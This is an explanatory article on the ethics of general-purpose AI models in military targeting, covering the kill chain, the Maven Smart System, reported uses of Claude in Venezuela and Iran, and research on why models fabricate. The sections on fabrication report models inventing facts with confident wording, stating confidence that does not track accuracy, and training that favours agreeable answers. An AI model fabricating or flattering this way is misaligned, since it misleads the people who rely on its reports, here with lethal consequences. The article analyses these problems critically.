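# Ethical objections to using general-purpose AI models in lethal targeting

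## What does a general-purpose AI model do in a targeting process?

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on very broad data and can be used for many different tasks. The most familiar kind is the language model, which produces text by predicting likely continuations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, many of which can now process images too. Their developers designed them for conversation, programming and office work. Armed forces have since begun using them to read intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, most visibly the United States in its 2026 war with Iran.

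People disagree about whether it is ethical to use general-purpose AI models in targeting. Critics say that the models sometimes produce false statements in confident prose, that nobody has shown how well they perform on military tasks, that an enemy could tamper with their inputs, and that their polished output discourages people from checking it. Defenders reply that people still make the decisions, and that staff make fewer mistakes when they can find the right document in seconds. Much depends on which of the many jobs in targeting the model does.

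### The kill chain, followed through one building

The targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) sets out a cycle of six phases, which a Joint Chiefs student guide lists as the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. The fifth phase contains a shorter sequence for targets that turn up during operations. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and soldiers call it the kill chain, according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference page from The Lightning Press. A fixed building would more often go through the longer cycle, but the work is much the same and is easier to see in the kill chain.

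Suppose an army is looking for the place where its enemy stores rocket parts. In the find step, an informant writes, in dialect, that lorries unload metal tubes at night at a warehouse on the edge of a town, and an intercepted phone call mentions the warehouse's street. A language model could translate both, summarise the rest of that day's intercepts and search years of old reports for the street name. These are ordinary office tasks, though the documents are unusual. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, describes language tools that might sift intercepted communications in several languages, but adds that sparse and scattered data in classified settings remain an obstacle. The volume of text explains much of the appeal. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials who put the volume at about 6 million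 pages a day for the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software.

Fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is and that it is the right one. In a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), Italy places positive identification in this step for dynamic targeting. Suppose three buildings on the street have similar roofs. The informant wrote "the old mill store", the caller said "the depot", and an image analyst supplied a grid reference. A language model that merges these reports will treat them as describing one place or several, and the merged paragraph will read smoothly either way. Suppose also that an aid agency's report from eight months ago mentions a food charity renting the east half of the building. The model's summary may include or omit that detail.

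Tracking means keeping watch until someone makes a decision. A drone films the yard for two weeks while image-recognition software counts lorries, and a language model could use the counts to write that deliveries peak between one and three in the morning. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns across time, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

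Most of the paperwork falls in the target step. Staff judge whether a strike would be lawful and worthwhile, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and ask a commander to approve. They also check the no-strike list of places that forces should leave alone, sometimes because the law protects them and sometimes, according to a reservation in NATO's doctrine, only as a matter of policy. A language model could draft the target file, which describes what the building is, what it does for the enemy and what stands around it. It could propose courses of action, such as bombing the warehouse at night, hitting the lorries on the open road, or waiting. It could also rank the warehouse against forty other candidates. RUSI lists creating and prioritising courses of action, and estimating collateral damage, among the jobs that AI-enabled tools do in the targeting cycle, but doesn't say which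 of these tools are language models. Ranking can affect which targets are struck, even if it looks like clerical work, because a commander with ten aircraft will probably start with the first ten names on the list.

In the engage step, an aircraft drops its bomb, and a language model has little to do beyond drafting orders and passing on messages. It has more to do in the assess step, which again involves text. Analysts look at new footage, and a model could compare reports from before and after the strike, search local social media for word of casualties, and draft the damage assessment. If the draft says "depot destroyed, no civilian presence" and nobody corrects it, that sentence goes into the archive, where later searches will find it.

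Only one of the six steps releases a weapon, and the model's text matters mostly in the other five. Each document draws on the one before, so a mistake in the first translation can carry through to every later document.

### What the law asks of the people in the chain

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three duties in the law of war that apply to every strike. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core principles.

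Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object such as a warehouse is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A warehouse would qualify if it held rocket parts but not if it held irrigation pipes. In its reservations to NATO doctrine, the United States declined the alliance's definition of distinction. It also defined a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat.

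Proportionality applies even when the target is military. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the charity still has staff in the east half, expected harm to them counts in that calculation.

The duty to take precautions means doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to limit civilian harm, for instance by picking a smaller weapon or a different hour, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out otherwise. A language model affects this duty more directly than the others. The officer who verifies the warehouse does so largely by reading, so if a model has written what the officer reads, the quality of the verification depends on the quality of that text. The duties stay with the people who plan and decide, because a software product cannot owe them.

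### How a language model differs from a detector

A developer builds a language model in two broad stages. In the first, it gathers an enormous body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers so that the token which actually came next in the text receives a higher probability. In symbols, for a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum

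L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large when the model gave the real continuations little probability and small when it gave them a lot. In the second stage people write sample answers and judge the model's own, and further training pushes the model towards answers of the kind they prefer. That is how a text predictor becomes an assistant that follows instructions.

The model produces one token at a time from these probabilities. If an analyst supplies the informant's message and the aid report, their words shift the probabilities, usually improving them a lot. But no separate step checks the finished sentence against the warehouse itself. The model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, which is the root of what people call hallucination or fabrication.

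Developers train a computer-vision detector on thousands of aerial images in which people have drawn boxes around the vehicles or launchers and labelled each box. Training adjusts the detector until its own boxes and labels match theirs as closely as possible. For each object it detects, it outputs only a position in the image, a label from a fixed list and a score, such as "lorry, 0.87". It can miss a lorry or mistake a bus for one, and testers can count such errors by running it on labelled images that were not used in training. According to CSIS, developers often train or fine-tune vision systems on domain-specific datasets for specific tasks, while language models learn from web text, books, code and other sources across many domains.

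A system built for one narrow task can still be unreliable. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. The paper calculates that this is a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed, and asks whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and the people in them. The line between narrow and general-purpose systems is also blurry, because general-purpose models can now read images and a developer can train one further on military material.

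### Both kinds in one product

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative, and its main builder is Palantir, a data-software company. According to a Pentagon official, it had over 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The system is built on data integration. According to CSIS, the US military command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry say that number has grown significantly since.

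Detectors find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen, where people can confirm or reject the label. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* adds that the system attaches confidence scores. A user can select a box, see which aircraft or other weapons are within reach, compare them by distance, time to strike and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. An algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons. CSIS does not describe that algorithm as a language model, and in principle a user could select a target and strike it without one.

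Language models are available through a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Company documentation that CSIS reviewed lists several tools in it. Maven Threads lets users carry out tasks and analyses on documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information and software. Maven Logic lets people who do not write code build and test functions that run on a language model. Another feature uses a policy library powered by a language model to help staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed planned rather than existing abilities. In it, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and advances parts of the plan from the same window.

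The two kinds of model can also be used together. In March 2026, Palantir described how detections from an outside vision system could be sent to Maven, where AI agents could answer questions about them. These agents are language models that software allows to use tools and take several steps on their own. In a second example, an agent used drone detections to recommend what to do next. If a vision system wrongly labels an object as a lorry, a language model can then base an analysis of supply routes on that error.

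How far units use these tools for actual strikes is harder to say, because most of the public detail comes from the seller and the rest from officials who choose what to disclose. One of the fuller accounts, The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, concerns logistics. It relays an interview with an official of US Transportation Command, who describes tools that his staff built inside Maven. One summarises diplomatic cables that affect the command's work, and another condenses the past day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds. The account rests on that single interview, but it shows how easily staff can build such tools. They made about 33 in two weeks, and about half remain in use. Summarising cables about landing rights is technically close to summarising reports about a warehouse.

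The model in use also varies over time and between applications. Anthropic's Claude powered the language layer at first. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, now says that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as Nvidia's have replaced it, and that the people building an application choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir makes no AI models itself, Sankar says in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026); it deploys other companies' models for specific uses. So one company trains the model, another connects it to the military's data, and a unit in the field may write the instructions that turn it into a targeting aid.

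### Support for a decision, or the decision itself

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Wood and colleagues note that militaries have used such systems since the 1970s. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Such weapons have also existed for decades, for example missiles that home in on radar transmitters. Sankar relies on this distinction when he rejects the idea that AI is picking the targets. "That's not what's happening," he said in the interview that Stan covers. He speaks for the seller, but his description of who formally decides fits what others report about Maven.

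Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that recommend targets. They argue that the second kind may let people hand over the task of deciding who might live or die, even where a human signs every order. They add that both kinds can make the same mistake, but the significance of their output differs. A language model can move between these roles within one conversation. An analyst might ask it to translate an informant's message, then an hour later ask for the five most urgent sites in the district. The software stays the same, but the second request changes the tool's moral character.

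### Which objections are about general-purpose models?

Many objections to "AI in war" would apply to any computer in a targeting cell. An objection is specific to general-purpose models only if it would weaken or disappear when a narrow, purpose-built tool did the same step, with the same target, commander and time pressure.

This test follows the reasoning of Wood and colleagues, who mainly argue that criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. They compare Clearview AI's face-recognition product with a tool from Primer that, according to the company, picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. Clearview's product raises concerns about bias in how it treats different faces. That concern mostly does not apply to Primer's tool, but poor training could lead it to flag a harmless local expression as suspect.

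One objection is that a general-purpose model may write "a second source confirms rocket storage" into the file when no second source exists. An object detector can mistake a water tank for a launcher, but it cannot invent a source. A translation-only tool falls in between, because it can insert words that the caller never said, but a linguist can check each line against the recording. The objection weakens as the tool's range of tasks narrows, so it is specific to general-purpose models.

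One objection to AI targeting is that nobody has shown it spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, analyses early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and finds increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology reduced it. The increase does not prove that the software caused the harm, particularly as Washington loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Project Maven began with computer vision, years before language models reached classified networks, so the objection applies to narrow tools as well and is not specific to general-purpose models. It may still be among the most serious objections to AI targeting as a whole.

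Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can occur with a simple image-recognition system, since an officer may too readily trust the yellow box it draws around a possible target. A language model can also give paragraphs of well-written reasons and revise its answer when the officer objects. If those features make people check less, the extra harm is specific to language models.

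Replacing a general-purpose model with a narrow tool is hardest to imagine at the fix step. No single narrow tool can interpret an informant's dialect, a phone transcript and an aid agency's report and determine whether they concern the same building. A fair comparison is with several narrow tools and an analyst who combines their results by hand. The analyst would be slower and might not remember that there is a charity in the east half of the building.

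## Where have commercial models been used, and what is the case for using them?

Most of what the public knows about general-purpose models in American military operations concerns Anthropic's Claude and two events of 2026: the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the war on Iran, which began on 28 February. Palantir and Anthropic had announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put a model there.

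### The capture of Maduro

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 13 February that the US military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, adds that the military had access to Claude through Palantir and that Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic declined to comment on any specific operation, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'* (2026).

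Axios then reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir with concerns about how the model had helped to plan and carry out the raid (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *The Cost of Conscience*, 2026). In a Reuters report, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon (reproduced by LexisNexis, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since Palantir is a contractor and not part of the Pentagon.

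Better evidence comes from a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled on 25 September on Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's ban on its products. According to Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, the ruling describes an Anthropic executive who raised concerns early in 2026 about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation". The judges did not name the operation, but Anthropic had filed press reports that identified it as the Maduro raid, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also reports.

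Despite her headline, Martinez writes that Claude's function in the raid remains undisclosed. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* lists Claude's use in Maduro's capture as "Fact", which also overstates the evidence. Claude probably played some part. The court documents list summarising threat assessments and translating intercepts among Claude's classified tasks, but they don't connect either to the raid.

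### The war on Iran

Officials have spoken more openly about AI in the Iran war, though rarely about Claude. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in a video that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and that AI tools could cut some work from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he named no system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave more detail the next day at a Palantir conference. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Stanley said Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target, and proposed a line of attack and the munitions.

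Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has since acknowledged that the department relied on a single model and had to move Maven's work off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Together, these statements confirm that commanders used Maven against Iran and that Maven had been running on Claude, but not what Claude contributed to any strike.

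American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, with Maven's help, according to CSIS. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, which averages about 340 a day. The total included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that the *New York Times* and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

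Public accounts of Claude's role come mainly from unnamed sources. Three people familiar with Maven told the *Washington Post* that the system, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and rank targets in real time, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two of them said that most parts of the military now used Maven with Claude daily. The technology site The Decoder relays the *Post*'s claim that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, and a *Guardian* report that it recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. One source said the combination of Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. Most of these accounts describe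 what "the system" did, and Maven contains much besides Claude.

### Did Claude draw up target lists?

A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, similarly describes Claude as an add-on that helps synchronise Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets. It also points out that the parts of Maven that merge data and assess bomb damage predate large language models.

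Other accounts conflict with this. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. BBC sources cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* said staff fed visual data from Maven into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. A person who had seen a Palantir demonstration added that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

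Some of this disagreement may be about words. Suppose an officer types a request for the ten most important missile batteries in a province. Claude could turn the request into a database query, another module could run the query, a ranking algorithm could order the results, and Claude could write them up. Someone at Anthropic could then truthfully say that Claude had not drawn up the list, although the officer got it by asking Claude. It matters more morally whether Claude's text changed which sites were on the list or how high they ranked, and the public accounts don't establish whether it did. A one-page brief could also matter a great deal even if it named no new targets, because the commander may read nothing else about the site.

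Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on a school at Minab on the first day of the war (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

### The models that replaced Claude

The Pentagon moved to ban Claude just as the war began, after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February, and a formal order in March required all Anthropic products to be removed from the department's systems within 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google meanwhile agreed to supply models for classified networks.

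Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. In September Michael said about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described Claude as embedded in Maven. Perhaps only some of Maven's applications had changed models, or perhaps Michael was describing what the department planned more than what it had done. The BBC's sources include former officials and contractors who have worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, so their account deserves some weight.

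Palantir's Shyam Sankar said a week later that the replacement had no operational impact, Stan reports. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play". Sankar's October list of replacements seems to be the latest public information on which models Maven uses. The Pentagon has not become more open since. After President Trump ordered a rebrand of its AI office, experts urged the office to give the public more information, as it used to do, Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

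In his one comparison of the models, Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He did not say which model made fewer mistakes. Evidence about mistakes is also largely missing from the public case for these tools.

### More material than analysts can read

Defenders usually begin with the volume of intelligence. According to CSIS, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan without anyone reviewing the footage. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Analysts also lost time fetching data from separate systems. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that his colleagues spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3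 per cent analysing it.

This is a strong argument for some kind of machine help, on humanitarian as well as military grounds. Footage that nobody watches may show a rocket crew, but it may also contain evidence that would have stopped a strike, such as children walking into the building next door.

This argument is weaker for language models in particular. Maxar's 85 years refers to time spent looking at images, which purpose-built detectors can sort. Cukor was describing a lack of data integration, and Maven provided that integration before it had Claude. Language models mostly help with text, where the defenders' case is stronger because it is harder to use narrow tools instead. The BBC's sources called Claude a critical tool for sorting through vast quantities of information.

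### Faster decisions with fewer people

The most quoted figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps needed about 20 people to match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American war in Iraq that began in 2003.

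The comparison provides little evidence about Claude, because Palantir only began bringing it to classified networks at the end of that period. It also compares an exercise with a war. In an exercise, the organisers usually know what the targets are, and nobody is killed because of a wrong label.

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without saying which steps or kinds of target it covers, or whether the time includes checking.

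How much software can speed up targeting without reducing human checking depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a target takes ten hours, of which people spend one checking the evidence and nine gathering it and writing it up. If software cuts the nine hours to one, the whole job takes two hours, a fivefold gain with no less checking. If checking took three of the original ten hours, the job would still take three hours even if software eliminated the other seven, so the gain could not exceed about 3.3 times unless people checked less.

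If checking takes a share *r* of the original time and nobody shortens it, the process can become at most 1/*r* times faster. A fivefold gain is therefore compatible with full checking only if checking took less than a fifth of the original time. If the fivefold and tenfold gains multiply to fifty, full checking must have taken less than 2 per cent. Cukor's rough figure for analysis was 3 per cent, which would limit the gain to about 33 times. These sums are rough, because staff work on many targets in parallel and the official may have meant something narrower, but they suggest that the largest claims about speed should lead readers to ask whether checking was cut.

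The same applies to staff numbers. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each handles a hundred times as many targets. That may matter little if most of the 2,000 were moving data between systems. Stanley has described staff working across eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". It matters more if some of them were second readers who caught the first reader's mistakes.

CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this claim on the software's design, which lets people validate AI-generated labels, and gives no figures for accuracy or civilian harm. The ability to reject a label is useful, but it doesn't show how often people reject the labels that are wrong.

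### Better precautions, and the comparison with people

Defenders can also argue that these tools make precautions better informed. According to CSIS, Maven shows information about civilian populations on the same screen as the targets and the available weapons. In the warehouse example, a language model might find the forgotten aid report about the charity. The law requires armies to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a search that once took a week now takes a minute, more verification becomes feasible, and one could even argue that an army with such a tool has a duty to use it.

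That is probably the best moral argument for general-purpose models in targeting. But it depends on staff using the tool to look for reasons not to strike, and the public demonstrations focus on getting from a detection to a strike. The published figures for Iran don't show how many targets staff removed from a list because of something a model found. Minab is also a difficult case for the argument, because commanders had Maven that day and preliminary findings pointed to outdated intelligence about the building.

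A related argument is that it would be unfair to reject a model for making mistakes if staff without it make more. People misread maps, forget reports and grow careless after a long shift. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that officials thought the Minab error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and came from "human error in wartime".

It is right to compare models with people, but the comparison should be between staff who use a model and staff who do not, with similar targets and similar time to work. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Maven. Without one, the fact that people make mistakes is a reason to test the model, but not yet to use it. The evidence from older tools is not encouraging, since CSIS offers evidence only on speed and staffing, and the Airwars investigation of Somalia found no sign that military AI had reduced civilian harm.

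A lower error rate can also go together with more wrongful strikes if the number of targets rises. If a force strikes 100 targets a day and 4 per cent are mistakes, it makes four wrongful strikes a day. If better tools halve the error rate to 2 per cent but let the force strike 1,000 targets a day, it makes 20. A defender of these tools may answer that the extra strikes shorten the war and so save lives overall. That could be true, but it depends on how wars end, which accuracy per target does not measure.

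### Where the saved time goes

Critics can use the defenders' own figures to support this point. Staff could use the time saved on paperwork to check each building again or to target more buildings. CSIS presents the 1,000 targets of the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If that is right, much of the saved time went to selecting more targets.

Klare describes a cycle in which the system can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. He also reports that many analysts think people have less and less time to review the software's proposals, which increases the risk of error. Defense One cites the Minab strike to argue that Maven let the targeting process run faster than people could validate its steps.

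The number of targets struck is weak evidence by itself, because it depends on aircraft, missiles and political orders as well as software. CSIS also does not explain how it arrived at its earlier baseline. The first day is a particularly poor measure because planners prepare for it long in advance. In the process that Defense One describes, an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets along with no-strike lists, a specialist matches weapons to them, a lawyer advises the commander, and other staff turn the results into a war plan and orders. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't mean anyone approved a target that quickly.

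On 11 March, with about 5,500 targets hit, Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". By 8 April the total had passed 13,000. Trump was boasting rather than counting what remained, and Iran may have moved equipment or brought out more of it. Still, the campaign had no shortage of targets, since it went on to hit some 7,500 more. Critics have a plausible account of how the time was spent, but to prove it they would need records of how long staff spent on each file before and after Maven.

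### Rivals who will use the tools anyway

Another argument is that refusing to use these models would only give the enemy an advantage. Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg made a version of it when he ordered that Maven become a permanent, separately funded programme. In a letter quoted in The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, he wrote that Maven would give troops the tools to "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries in all domains". Michael applies the same reasoning to the choice of model, arguing that a force tied to one that has fallen behind puts its own soldiers at a disadvantage.

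The argument has moral weight because a commander has a duty to those soldiers and to the civilians behind them, and destroying launchers before they fire protects both. DefenseScoop reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after ten days of war that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic-missile attacks by 90 per cent. If AI tools hastened that fall by even a day or two, they may have saved lives. But Caine's figures do not separate the effect of the software from that of the bombs, aircraft and planning.

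The argument also has limits. It supports having good tools, which might include narrow ones, but it supports fielding them only if they work. Hitting a grain store with a missile gives no advantage over the enemy, however quickly staff chose the target. Every government can also make the same argument about every other, so by itself it would justify any tool that a rival might adopt. According to Defense One, Joshi sees "operational excellence" in the Iran campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war.

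### A person still decides

Officials and sellers most often defend these models by saying that humans make the final decision. Cooper said in his video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Defense One states that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets.

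There is no good reason to think these statements are false, and they answer the charge that a chatbot launched missiles at Iran. They don't address what the person approving a strike had to base the decision on. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely on the machine's output, Klare reports. An officer who has the source documents, an hour to read them and a colleague willing to object is in a much better position to refuse a strike than one who has a one-page summary and forty more files waiting, though both count as the human who decides. Cooper's statement doesn't indicate which situation was more common in the war on Iran, or how often officers in either one refused a strike.

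## Why does fabricated output matter morally in targeting?

An officer with a one-page summary and forty more files waiting has to take most of the summary on trust. If a language model wrote it, some of its sentences may be fabrications, and the difficulty is that the officer usually can't tell which sentences to doubt, or how many there are. Mistakes alone are no objection to using a model, since every source of intelligence makes them.

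### Why language models fabricate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute fabricated output to how developers train and score models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the cause lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every sentence, so a large model learns them almost perfectly. Birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text mentions someone's birthday once or not at all, nothing else in the text helps to work it out, but the model still learns that a date usually comes next. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting ready-made statements into valid and invalid ones. They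 prove that, apart from some correction terms that are often small,

share of outputs that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false birthdays. As a rule of thumb, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been through the first stage of training will probably get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Much of a target file consists of similar facts, such as grid references, street names and the date a charity moved in.

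Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess that is unlikely to be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. "I don't know" earned no credit in nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". At a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if *p* − 9(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.9. For a claim that could get people killed, an army might want a threshold of 99 per cent and a penalty of 99 points. A developer that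 sells one model to students, offices and armies has little reason to make such a high threshold the default, because the model would leave many ordinary questions unanswered. But if the instructions state the threshold, the same model could in principle serve both cautious and casual customers.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations for fabrication. One is a mathematical argument that every language model will produce false output on some inputs. The other is that the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that fabrication is inevitable. They point out that a system would never fabricate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know". But such a system couldn't merge an informant's message with an intercepted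 phone call.

### Confident wording and calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system sounds and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. She may often be wrong, but people know how much to trust each forecast.

After the first stage of training, language models can be well calibrated in the narrow sense that the probabilities they assign to answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers.

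An officer sees only the model's words, not those probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but that the confidence they state follows a different, almost unrelated signal. Calibration improved considerably when the researchers adjusted the models so that stated confidence followed the first signal, so the problem may be partly fixable.

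Fluent wording shouldn't make the officer more confident in a claim either. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false, and a language model's prose is about equally fluent in both cases.

Detail is also a poor guide to whether an answer is fabricated. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming requests that nobody could fulfil or that referred to things that don't exist. The fabricated answers included version numbers, troubleshooting tables and quotations from vendors' manuals. The two oldest models hedged 4 per cent of their fabrications. The three models that fabricated least hedged 29 per cent of theirs, which still left most without any warning.

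Officers could instead ask the model for a percentage. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models were asked which of several answers a 17-year-old had written and how sure they were. Their stated confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. For five of the six, it was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. This is one narrow and rather odd task, and other results are more encouraging. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to solve. They excluded 13 and had it attempt the rest. Given one problem it solved and one it didn't, its earlier estimates would rank the solved one higher about 71 per cent of the time, compared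 with 50 per cent by chance.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual odds of being right. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. An army therefore can't assume that the most accurate model's confidence is also the most trustworthy. It would have to measure calibration separately, on its own kind of questions.

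### How often do current models fabricate?

Fabrication rates vary enormously with the task. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in fields such as business, health and law. In the original version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, scores ran from −100 to 100, with a penalty for wrong answers but none for declining to answer. The best score at launch was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. By September 2026, less than a year and a half later, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

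In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest fabrication rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11. The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 11 per cent, about four of its other 40 responses are false, and the rest are refusals or partial answers. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost everything, which may be why MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older version.

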